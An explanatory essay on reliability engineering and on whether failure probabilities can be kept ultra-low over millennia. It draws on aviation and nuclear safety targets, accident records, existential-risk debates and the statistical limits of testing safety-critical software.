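# Reliability engineering and the limits on keeping failure probabilities ultra-low for millennia

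## Failure rates and survival over thousands of years

Reliability engineers estimate how often technical systems fail and design them to fail less often. Their strictest targets apply to aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, where one failure can kill hundreds of people or far more. The best-known target, from civil aviation, is that each kind of catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Such targets are set for machines that serve for decades, but planners of nuclear waste repositories must plan for tens of thousands of years or more. Some philosophers and AI researchers ask whether a civilisation could protect itself for millions or billions of years.

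The failure rate of a system, also called its hazard rate, is its probability of failing per unit of time, given that it has survived so far. For a safeguard that sits idle until an emergency, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed.

Redundancy means having more components able to do a job than the job needs. Suppose a reactor has three emergency pumps, any one of which can cool it, and each fails to start once in a thousand demands. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all of them fail together. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't change the others' chances of failing. If all three draw on a single power supply that is dead once in 100,000 demands, the reactor loses its cooling at least that often, which is ten thousand times the calculated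 rate. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several redundant components. The usual defence is diversity, which means using components that differ in design, maker, location or principle, so that one flaw does not affect them all.

### The survival formula

Let the failure rate have a constant value λ (lambda). Over a short interval the system survives with a probability of 1 minus λ times the length of the interval. To last a long time it has to survive every such interval in turn, so the probabilities multiply, and as the intervals shrink the product approaches

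S(t) = exp(−λt)

Here S(t) is the probability that the system is still working at time t, and exp is the exponential function. When λt is small, the chance of failure by time t is close to λt.

A year has about 8,766 hours, so a rate of one failure per billion hours equals about 8.8 failures per million years, and the average time to failure is about 114,000 years. At that rate, the chance of failure is 0.9% over 1,000 years and 8.4% over 10,000 years, and failure is close to certain over a million years.

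| Period | One hazard at one in a billion hours | A hundred such hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.09% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 years | 0.9% | 58% |
| 10,000 years | 8.4% | 99.98% |
| 100,000 years | 58% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 years | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The right-hand column matters more for complicated systems. When any one of several separate hazards can end a system, its overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each hazard. These chances are exponentials, so multiplying them adds the hazard rates. A hundred hazards that each meet the aviation figure have a combined rate of 8.8 in 10,000 per year, which makes the system more likely than not to fail within a millennium.

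The same formula can be solved for the failure rate needed to reach a chosen lifetime. A 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years requires a total rate of about one in a million per year, roughly a ninth of the aviation figure. A 99% chance of lasting a billion years requires about 10⁻¹¹ per year, nearly a million times lower than the aviation figure. If a hundred hazards contribute equally to that total, each must have a rate of about 10⁻¹³ per year.

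Assuming a constant failure rate is optimistic for most hardware, because it implies that a component that has run for ten thousand years is as likely to last another year as a new one. Metal fatigues and insulation cracks with age, so a rate measured over the first few decades of service is a poor guide to the rate in the ten-thousandth year.

### Why the rate has to fall

If the failure rate λ is constant, the probability of survival falls towards zero over time, however small λ is. Lowering λ through redesign only postpones failure.

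If the failure rate changes over time, λt is replaced by the area under the curve of the rate plotted against time. The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this to human extinction and comparable catastrophes. The probability of surviving forever is above zero only if the total area is finite, which roughly means that the rate has to keep falling towards zero. In the paper's model, halting technological progress would fix the rate at its positive value at the time, so the probability of surviving forever would be zero.

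How fast the risk falls also matters. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century, and in each later century it is 1% divided by the century's number (0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on). The risks then add up without limit and the system is certain to fail eventually, although the chance that it fails within ten billion years is only about 17%. If the 1% is instead divided by the square of the century's number (0.25%, 0.11% and so on), the risks add up to only about 1.6%, and the system has a 98% chance of never failing. An inverse-square fall is therefore enough to make permanent survival likely, although the philosopher David Thorstad, replying to comments on his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suggested that most models need the risk to fall exponentially or faster.

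Some things seem to become safer with age. Lindy's law is the observation that the expected remaining life of a non-perishable thing, such as a technology, grows in proportion to its present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of lifetimes from it. The failure rate in such a distribution falls in inverse proportion to age, too slowly for its total over unlimited time to be finite, so failure is eventually certain. Even over shorter periods, the chance of survival can be low. Under this distribution, if expected remaining life equals present age, a 200-year-old institution has a 1% chance of reaching 2,000.

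A measured failure rate can also fall without anything becoming safer. Suppose half of a large set of vaults fail at a rate of one in a thousand per year and the other half at one in a million. The average rate starts at about one in two thousand. After 10,000 years, the rate among the survivors is close to one in a million because nearly all the poor vaults have failed. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) restates the general result that the failure rate of such a mixture falls steadily towards the lowest rate in it. That lowest rate is still above zero here, so the good vaults eventually fail too.

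### Existential security and the time of perils

Much of the interest in such long periods comes from work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse with no recovery. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that humanity's first task is to reach existential security, which he described as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The forum post *What is existential security* includes his arithmetic. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If each century's risk were a tenth lower than the one before (1%, 0.9%, 0.81%), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%. Ord compared this to a fixed budget of risk that all future generations have to share. He thought the decline might need only constant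 effort, because institutions and knowledge built in one century also reduce risk in later ones, and because dangerous new technologies may run out.

The same post adds, however, that a low enough constant rate is enough if the future has a physical end. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years is about 1%. That rate is almost a billion times lower than the aviation figure.

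Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown good reason to expect a fall on this scale, and he argues that a great deal depends on whether one occurs. *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model, taken from Ord, in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1%. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting the present century and everything after it, so the r cancels and the gain is fv. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth as much as halving a risk of 2%, and no cut to this century's risk can be worth more than one century. A world that survives this century faces the same risk in the next, so in this model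 a high current risk does not make reducing it astronomically valuable, although people who believe the risk is high often think it does.

Humanity could face high risk now and still survive for millennia if it is in what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils, in which risk will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad sets the risk at 20% per century during the perils and calculates the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century, the reduction is worth 16 times the value of one century. With a later risk of 0.01%, it is worth 160 times. If the perils last fifty centuries, it is worth about a tenth of one century in either case, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the risk fell.

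The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours is equivalent to 0.09% per century. A civilisation would therefore only just reach the 0.1% level if all its risks combined equalled the target for a single kind of aircraft failure.

Thorstad examines three arguments for a lasting fall in risk:

- **Growing wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad answers that several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would multiply the population that such a government answers for by at most twenty. The fall in risk would have to be far larger than that.
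- **Growing wealth.** Aschenbrenner had argued in earlier work that richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that in this model consumption drives the risk, whereas the feared dangers come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous in itself (a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it), and nations may spend much less than the optimum.
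- **Settling space.** Other planets protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 this century and total risk at one in six.

He leaves aside, as too large for the paper, the further argument that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

His second complaint is about how people state the numbers. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, imagined a billion people living on Earth for a further billion years, and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that stating this as a small change in cumulative risk hides an enormous change in risk per century. If the risk is constant, it has to be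 below about 1.8 in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting those billion years. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but his formula gives 1.8.) Estimates of 15 to 20% for this century are about a hundred thousand times higher. Keeping the risk that low also requires cooperation between generations that cannot bargain with or punish one another. A single generation that runs a risk of one in ten reduces humanity's chance of survival about as much as a hundred thousand generations that each run a risk of one in a million.

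The arithmetic is right for a constant rate, but the most persuasive replies are based on the claim that the rate will not be constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have rebuilt the argument from wealth so that technology itself raises the risk. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future they stand to lose matters more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough, total risk over all time is finite. This answers Thorstad's point about consumption, but not his doubt that real governments behave like the planner.

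A commenter on Thorstad's forum post argued instead that worlds that survive the next 79 centuries are mostly ones where the risk was lower all along, rather than ones that faced a 10% risk each century and kept getting lucky, so the 80th century is probably safer too. This is the same reasoning as in the mixture of vaults, and it has the same limit. The expected risk falls only as far as the risk in the safest kind of world that had a real chance of existing.

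The best reply to Thorstad's pessimistic result comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, according to *Duration of the time of perils*, a forum reference page. He lists developments that could bring the risk close to zero within a few centuries, including cheap detection of pathogens, local production that can regrow after a disaster, and AI systems that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The argument doesn't require confidence that these will work. With a 50% chance of reaching a state where the risk is one in a million per century, the average future lasts about half a million centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Thorstad's result requires being more than 99% sure that no such state will ever come about.

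Shulman seems to be right that uncertainty about the time of perils is not enough to make the expected future short. One participant in the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* objects that preventing extinction this year may mostly postpone it to the next, but that objection concerns the value of acting now and doesn't settle whether a safe state is possible. Shulman's reply does require a real possibility of a safe state with a failure rate far below any in the table above. His list gives reasons to hope for one but doesn't estimate any rates.

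Another commenter on Thorstad's post thought engineering gave reason for more confidence. Engineers routinely make failures thousands of times rarer, and in computing each added unit of resources can roughly halve the chance of error, so a civilisation trying to survive ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane. The halving depends on the units failing independently, and the commenter expected most of the remaining risk to come from scenarios where they do not.

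## How aviation, nuclear power and weapons programmes set and meet their targets

Aviation's figure of one in a billion hours began as a division calculation in the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was deciding what to require of the supersonic airliner Concorde. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes this history. The circular advises manufacturers on how to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough.

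The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, so all system failures together should cause fewer than one in ten million hours. Checking that every hazard on an aircraft added up to less than this turned out to be impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an airliner has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions (system failures that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft) and gave each an equal share:

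10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, and assuming a hundred conditions made the work manageable. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach three times the overall ceiling. The FAA adopted the per-condition limit in 1982 and still uses it.

The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often, up to about once in ten million hours if they could kill a few people and once in 100,000 hours if they would only reduce safety margins significantly. It also defines the strictest level in words, by saying that the failure is not expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. This definition is consistent with the numerical limit only when applied to one failure condition at a time. If a fleet flies 100 million hours, any one condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever occurring. If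 all hundred conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average.

The figure is an average over the fleet's operating life and assumes that airlines maintain the aircraft by approved procedures throughout. It therefore covers a few decades during which airlines regularly inspect the aircraft.

### What the figure leaves out

The FAA applies the number only to "statistically controllable" causes, which in practice means failures regular enough for engineers to estimate their rates. Manufacturers have to assume that any one part will fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the aircraft survives. The main exception is a failure that any experienced person would agree could not happen, and the FAA forbids manufacturers to use probabilities to argue this. If a manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA treats them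 as a single failure. The three pumps that shared a power supply in the earlier example would therefore count as one part.

Engineers can still multiply probabilities for combinations of independent failures, including latent faults, which stay unnoticed until someone checks the part or needs it. The FAA generally wants the chance that such a fault is present to stay below one in a thousand. The other failure needed to cause a disaster can then have a rate of one in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the hidden part also fails once in a million hours, someone has to test it every thousand hours to stay within the one-in-a-thousand limit. If nobody tested it for a century of continuous running, the chance that it had failed would be 58%, and the combined rate would be almost 600 times the 10⁻⁹ limit.

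The calculation leaves out human error because the FAA doesn't think it feasible to put probabilities on the mistakes of pilots or mechanics. Analysts can assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response is not too demanding. Design mistakes, including those in software, aren't given probabilities either, and manufacturers try to prevent them through disciplined development and checking. The calculation also wouldn't include an assembly error like the missing bolts that let a door plug blow out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024.

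The FAA states that the probability values are not its goals for accident rates, and that a calculation that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Targets in other fields

Nuclear regulators set a limit for the whole plant. In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, and it set a similar goal for cancer. Doses to the public are hard to predict, so in practice the NRC uses a simpler measure, the frequency of core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly. This should be below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. In 1999 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic energy agency, recommended the same figure for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. Unlike the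 FAA's figure, these totals include estimates of operator error.

In 1968 the US defence official Carl Walske issued what is now called the Walske criterion for accidental nuclear detonation. In normal storage and handling, the chance that malfunctioning components set off a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For each accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. Designers try to meet these limits by surrounding the detonation circuits with a barrier. Switches called strong links let electricity through only after receiving a distinctive signal. Other components, called weak links, are meant to fail early in a fire and leave the weapon inert before the strong links fail.

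Railway signalling uses figures much like aviation's. European Union rules amended in 2015 require no further risk reduction for a technical function whose failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, once its failure rate is shown to be at or below one in a billion operating hours. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. For systems in continuous use, level 4 requires a rate of between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. For safeguards that operate less than once a year, it requires a probability of failing when needed of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The standard normally doesn't allow engineers to claim anything better for a single electronic system.

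| Target | Limit and unit | Approximate rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, one catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, averaged over the fleet's life | 10⁻⁹ |
| Airliner, all system failures (the original British ceiling) | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 10⁻⁷ |
| Existing reactor, core damage from all causes assessed | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 10⁻⁸ |
| Nuclear weapon, normal conditions | 10⁻⁹ per weapon lifetime | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, for a 30-year life |
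| Nuclear weapon, in an accident | 10⁻⁶ per accident | none |
| European railway function | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour | 10⁻⁹ |
| IEC 61508 level 4, continuous use | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| IEC 61508 level 4, occasional use | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | none |

Spread over a thirty-year life, the one-in-a-billion limit for weapons is about 260,000 times stricter per hour than the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft. It is also the only one of these limits that would keep the chance of failure low over millennia. Suppose a country kept 4,000 weapons, all exactly at the limit, and replaced them every thirty years for 10,000 years. The chance of even one accidental detonation in normal conditions would be about 0.13%. A single reactor site held at the core-damage limit for the same period would have a 63% chance of core damage. The weapons figure excludes deliberate use and holds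 only if every generation of replacements is as safe as the first.

### Accident records against the targets

Airliners have done better than the British authority assumed. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents in 1,969 million flight hours since 1959, or about one per three million hours. There were 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, when the fleet flew roughly 650 million hours, judging by the Flight Safety Foundation's figure of 1,260 million hours flown by the end of 2014. That is one fatal accident per 21 million hours, about a twentieth of the rate the British started from.

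Only some of these accidents are relevant to the target for aircraft systems. Boeing classes five of the 31 as failures of a system or component, or one per 130 million hours. That rate is less than a tenth of the original ceiling of one per ten million. Some of the classifications are debatable. The regional tables include only one of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in this class, although the same automatic system brought down both aircraft. Boeing also leaves out Air India flight 171, which lost engine thrust after take-off in June 2025 and crashed, killing 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. Adding the other 737 MAX crash and the Air India crash would raise the rate to one per 93 million hours, still well below the ceiling.

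Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) also omits the Air India 171 crash. It puts the fatal accident rate for jets in 2025 at 0.09 per million flights, which would rise to 0.11 if the crash were included. The airline trade association IATA (2026) includes the crash and also counts turboprops. It reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016.

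These totals can't confirm that any particular failure condition meets the one-in-a-billion limit. A condition exactly at the limit, shared by every jet in the world, would probably have occurred once or not at all in the last ten years. The totals also depend as much on how people operate aircraft as on the aircraft themselves. According to IATA, African airlines had 5.4 jet accidents of all kinds per million flights over the past five years, while airlines in North Asia had 0.14. Airlines everywhere buy mostly from the same few manufacturers, so design can hardly explain this nearly fortyfold gap.

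There is less operating data for reactors, and it is less reassuring. Three accidents have wrecked the cores of five commercial power reactors: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which gives a rate of about one wrecked core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700.

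At the limit of one in 10,000, two core-damage accidents would have been expected. The chance of seeing at least the three accidents that occurred was about one in three, whereas the chance of at least five damaged cores was about one in twenty. Counting accidents is the fairer test because a single tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. But earlier partial meltdowns, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, bring the number of damaged cores to about ten, far more than the target allows. Some of those reactors were obsolete early designs, and most of the accidents happened before the limit was set. The record therefore suggests that the world's reactors as a whole have not met the target, but it does not show whether modern ones do. The stricter limit for new plants is even harder to check against the record, because 400 reactors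 running exactly at that limit would have one core-damage accident in 250 years.

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The United States has built about 70,000 warheads, and from that many lifetimes without an accidental detonation, we can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about one in 23,000 per weapon. The criterion is more than 40,000 times stricter, so confidence that weapons meet it has to come from physics and design analysis.

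### Why airliners do so well

The aviation record is a puzzle for anyone who doubts that engineers can predict such low failure rates. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, shares that doubt, and his *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) tries to solve the puzzle. No laboratory can test a system for a billion hours, so engineers test the parts and multiply the results, assuming that redundant parts fail independently. Downer argues that neither step is reliable enough to establish such low rates. A test is only as good as its resemblance to real use, and nobody can list all the differences that might matter. For instance, engineers test engines by firing dead birds into them from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and experts still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Small doubts of this kind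 do little harm to an ordinary estimate but can make a claim of one in a billion meaningless.

His answer is that regulators don't really rely on these calculations. They look at how earlier airliners performed, check that the changes in a new model will do no harm, and expect it to be about as reliable as the last one. This works for three reasons. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, so rare failures show up. Manufacturers change the basic design slowly, so old experience still applies. They adopted computer-mediated "fly-by-wire" controls and composite materials, for example, only after decades of military use. And investigators work hard to explain each crash. After two of the early Comet jets broke up in the 1950s, they found that metal fatigue had started at the corners of square openings in the cabin. Pressure tests had missed this weakness, and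 airliner windows have had rounded corners ever since.

Downer uses Concorde, the aircraft for which the one-in-a-billion figure was invented, as his example of what happens without these advantages. Its wings, materials, speed and altitude were all new to airlines, and only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights, and one crashed near Paris in 2000. That is 20 crashes per million flights, at least ten times the rate for conventional jets of the period. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a single crash is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 110 per million. Concorde made too few flights for anyone to know whether it met its target.

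Downer argues that reactors are in the same position as Concorde. There are only about 400, of several basic types and generations, and builders adapt each one to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how little those designs had in common with plants elsewhere. Downer points out that if this is true, decades of safe running at one plant are also little evidence of another's safety. Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. He concludes that reactors are probably less reliable than the calculations suggest, and that their reliability is also harder to assess.

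He seems right about whole plants, but he understates what the nuclear industry can learn from individual parts. Plants of different designs use similar pumps, valves and diesel generators, and pooled records give decent estimates of how often each fails. These records help less with rare combinations of failures, where his argument is strongest.

If Downer is right, aviation is a poor precedent for a safeguard that has to protect a whole civilisation. Airliners became safe through hundreds of fatal crashes because the industry survived each one and could investigate it and improve. If a safeguard exists in only one copy, engineers have no fleet to learn from, and if its first serious failure is permanent, nobody can use what it reveals to build a better one.

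### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within two years of the type entering service, even though it was the fourth generation of a design that had changed slowly since its first flight in 1967. The MAX's larger engines altered the way it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

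Boeing had misclassified the hazard. Its assessment rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The allowed failure rate was therefore one per 100,000 hours instead of one per billion, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply, so Boeing could let MCAS act on the reading of one sensor.

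The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that caused it, so the pilots in those tests faced none of the other alarms that the fault set off in the real cockpits. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. A more precise failure rate for the sensor would not have exposed the mistake, which was made before any probabilities were calculated. In response, Congress passed a law on certification in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 circular follows the law's instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

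The case is also evidence against a simple reading of Downer. Service experience helps only if someone correctly judges which changes are small. Here, both the manufacturer and the regulator treated a new system that could control the tail as a minor addition to a familiar aircraft.

Defenders of quantified assessment can fairly answer that the method would have worked if Boeing had followed it honestly. If the company had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden relying on one sensor, whatever the probability of failure. The FAA has never offered the numbers as a substitute for judgement, and it defends keeping the 1960s values on the ground that safety in service has been acceptable. The clearest warning between the two crashes also came from a quantitative analysis, in which the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its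 lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the huge pipe break on which designers had concentrated. Four years later, problems of this kind, a stuck valve and confused operators, caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

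Its overall estimate did less well. The estimated chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years when Three Mile Island melted down. If the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was at most 2.5%. One accident can't prove the figure wrong, but the case for using these assessments to find weak points is much stronger than the case for trusting their totals as forecasts.

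## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

A new safeguard has no service record, so its builders have to rely on tests, calculations and proofs. Tests give the most direct evidence of a failure rate, but the length of a test limits how low a rate it can demonstrate. Under the survival formula, a system with failure rate λ gets through a test of t hours without failing with probability exp(−λt). If λ equals 3/t, that probability is exp(−3), or about 5%. When a system passes the test, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/t, because a system with a higher rate would have failed at least 95% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/t. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies both multipliers to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

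To support a failure rate of one per billion hours, a system has to run for three billion hours without failing, which would take a single unit about 342,000 years. The commercial jets in Boeing's statistics have flown a total of just under two billion hours since 1959, so even if none had ever failed, that would not be enough hours to support the rate.

For a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, the total failure rate must be about 10⁻¹¹ per year. Demonstrating that by testing would take 300 billion failure-free years, about 22 times the age of the universe.

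Running many copies at once shortens the test, but only if short runs are a fair sample of long ones. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that a million copies running for an hour each give no assurance that any copy will run for two hours. One of their examples is a program that counts its own runs with a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong.

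### Ways around the testing limit

The limit is looser for systems that act rarely. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the system handles ten inputs a second and engineers test it at normal speed, they will wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait is 1.3 years.

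By the same reasoning, a safeguard that is needed once a century could meet the 10⁻¹¹ target with a probability of failure on demand of one in a billion. Three billion tests of a tenth of a second each would take one computer less than ten years. The hard part would be knowing which emergencies to simulate, since the tests count only if they resemble what the safeguard will face.

Engineers can test a very simple program on every possible input, which removes the need to estimate its reliability statistically. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it could test every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million combinations, in under four hours. Adding one 32-bit input would increase the time to 1.8 million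 years.

Another approach is to extrapolate from debugging. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers find and fix faults, then use it to predict the latest version's rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

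Testing tends to find frequent faults first, so each further gain in reliability takes longer. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. Reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times that long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Every fix can also introduce a new fault, which most reliability growth models leave out.

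Fault-tolerant software is meant to overcome the limit through redundancy. Separate teams write several versions of a program, and the system uses the majority result. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently of one another, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%.

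Testers could try to measure how often the versions fail together, but this rate has to be as low as the target for the whole system, so measuring it takes as long as testing the system itself. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but in the example they do so once in ten million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can reveal strong dependence, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson's did in 1986, but they cannot rule out dependence at such low failure rates.

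### What a clean record adds to prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to use that knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and adjusts them as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what happens to an assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t is

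t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another period without failure as long as the first is therefore 50%. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of a million more failure-free hours is about one in a thousand.

They admit that assuming total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after a thousand hours of testing without failure, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor had to start with a 46% chance. The test raised it by only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief.

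A good development method doesn't supply a strong enough prior either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes in a row, the formula still gives a one-in-22 chance that the next product will fall short.

Choosing a prior is risky because assessors rarely have grounds for a complete set of probabilities. They often pick a mathematically convenient curve, and with no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the curve's shape. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement that the assessor can justify from the evidence, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this figure". Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that infinitely many priors are consistent with such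 a statement. The method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Prior confidence in a system can reduce the testing needed to show that it is safe. For a self-driving car, classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as an average American driver. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than that, 69 million miles are enough. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) consider an assessor who is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous design faults. After any period of safe operation, this assessor can be at least 94% confident that the system will operate safely for a further period five times as long. For a further period a hundred times as long, their formula gives only about 90.5%, barely above the initial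 90%.

Over very long periods, the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no design faults matters most. A system without design faults can't fail because of one, so if the 90% confidence is justified, the chance that a design fault will cause a failure is at most 10%, even over a billion years. Under a constant failure rate above zero, by contrast, failure is eventually certain. To justify confidence over cosmic timescales, an assessor therefore needs good reason to believe that the design has no faults, which testing can't provide.

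The calculations also assume that the tests fairly represent future use. According to Ladkin, future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones, and testers must have noticed every failure. Hidden dependencies make the first condition hard to check. In one case he describes, developers assured assessors that their software did not use satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

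Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the use of failure rates for most software. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run correctly for four years and failed the next day. Four years without a leap day are not a fair sample of the calendar, so the example doesn't refute the statistics, but it does suggest that the objection gets stronger as the period gets longer. A safeguard meant to last 10,000 years will encounter dates, equipment and political conditions that nobody could have sampled during its first fifty years.

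Tests may also depend on one another, so that a program that passes one is likely to pass the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows for this and finds that, as a program passes more tests without failing, a conservative assessor's confidence that it meets the target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A program slightly worse than the target can pass a huge number of tests if its failures come in clusters, whereas one that just meets the target and fails at random would probably have failed by then. A very long run without failures can therefore be evidence for the worse program. Not every kind of doubt about independence has this effect, but an assessor who cannot rule out such clustering cannot count on reaching the required confidence by testing for longer.

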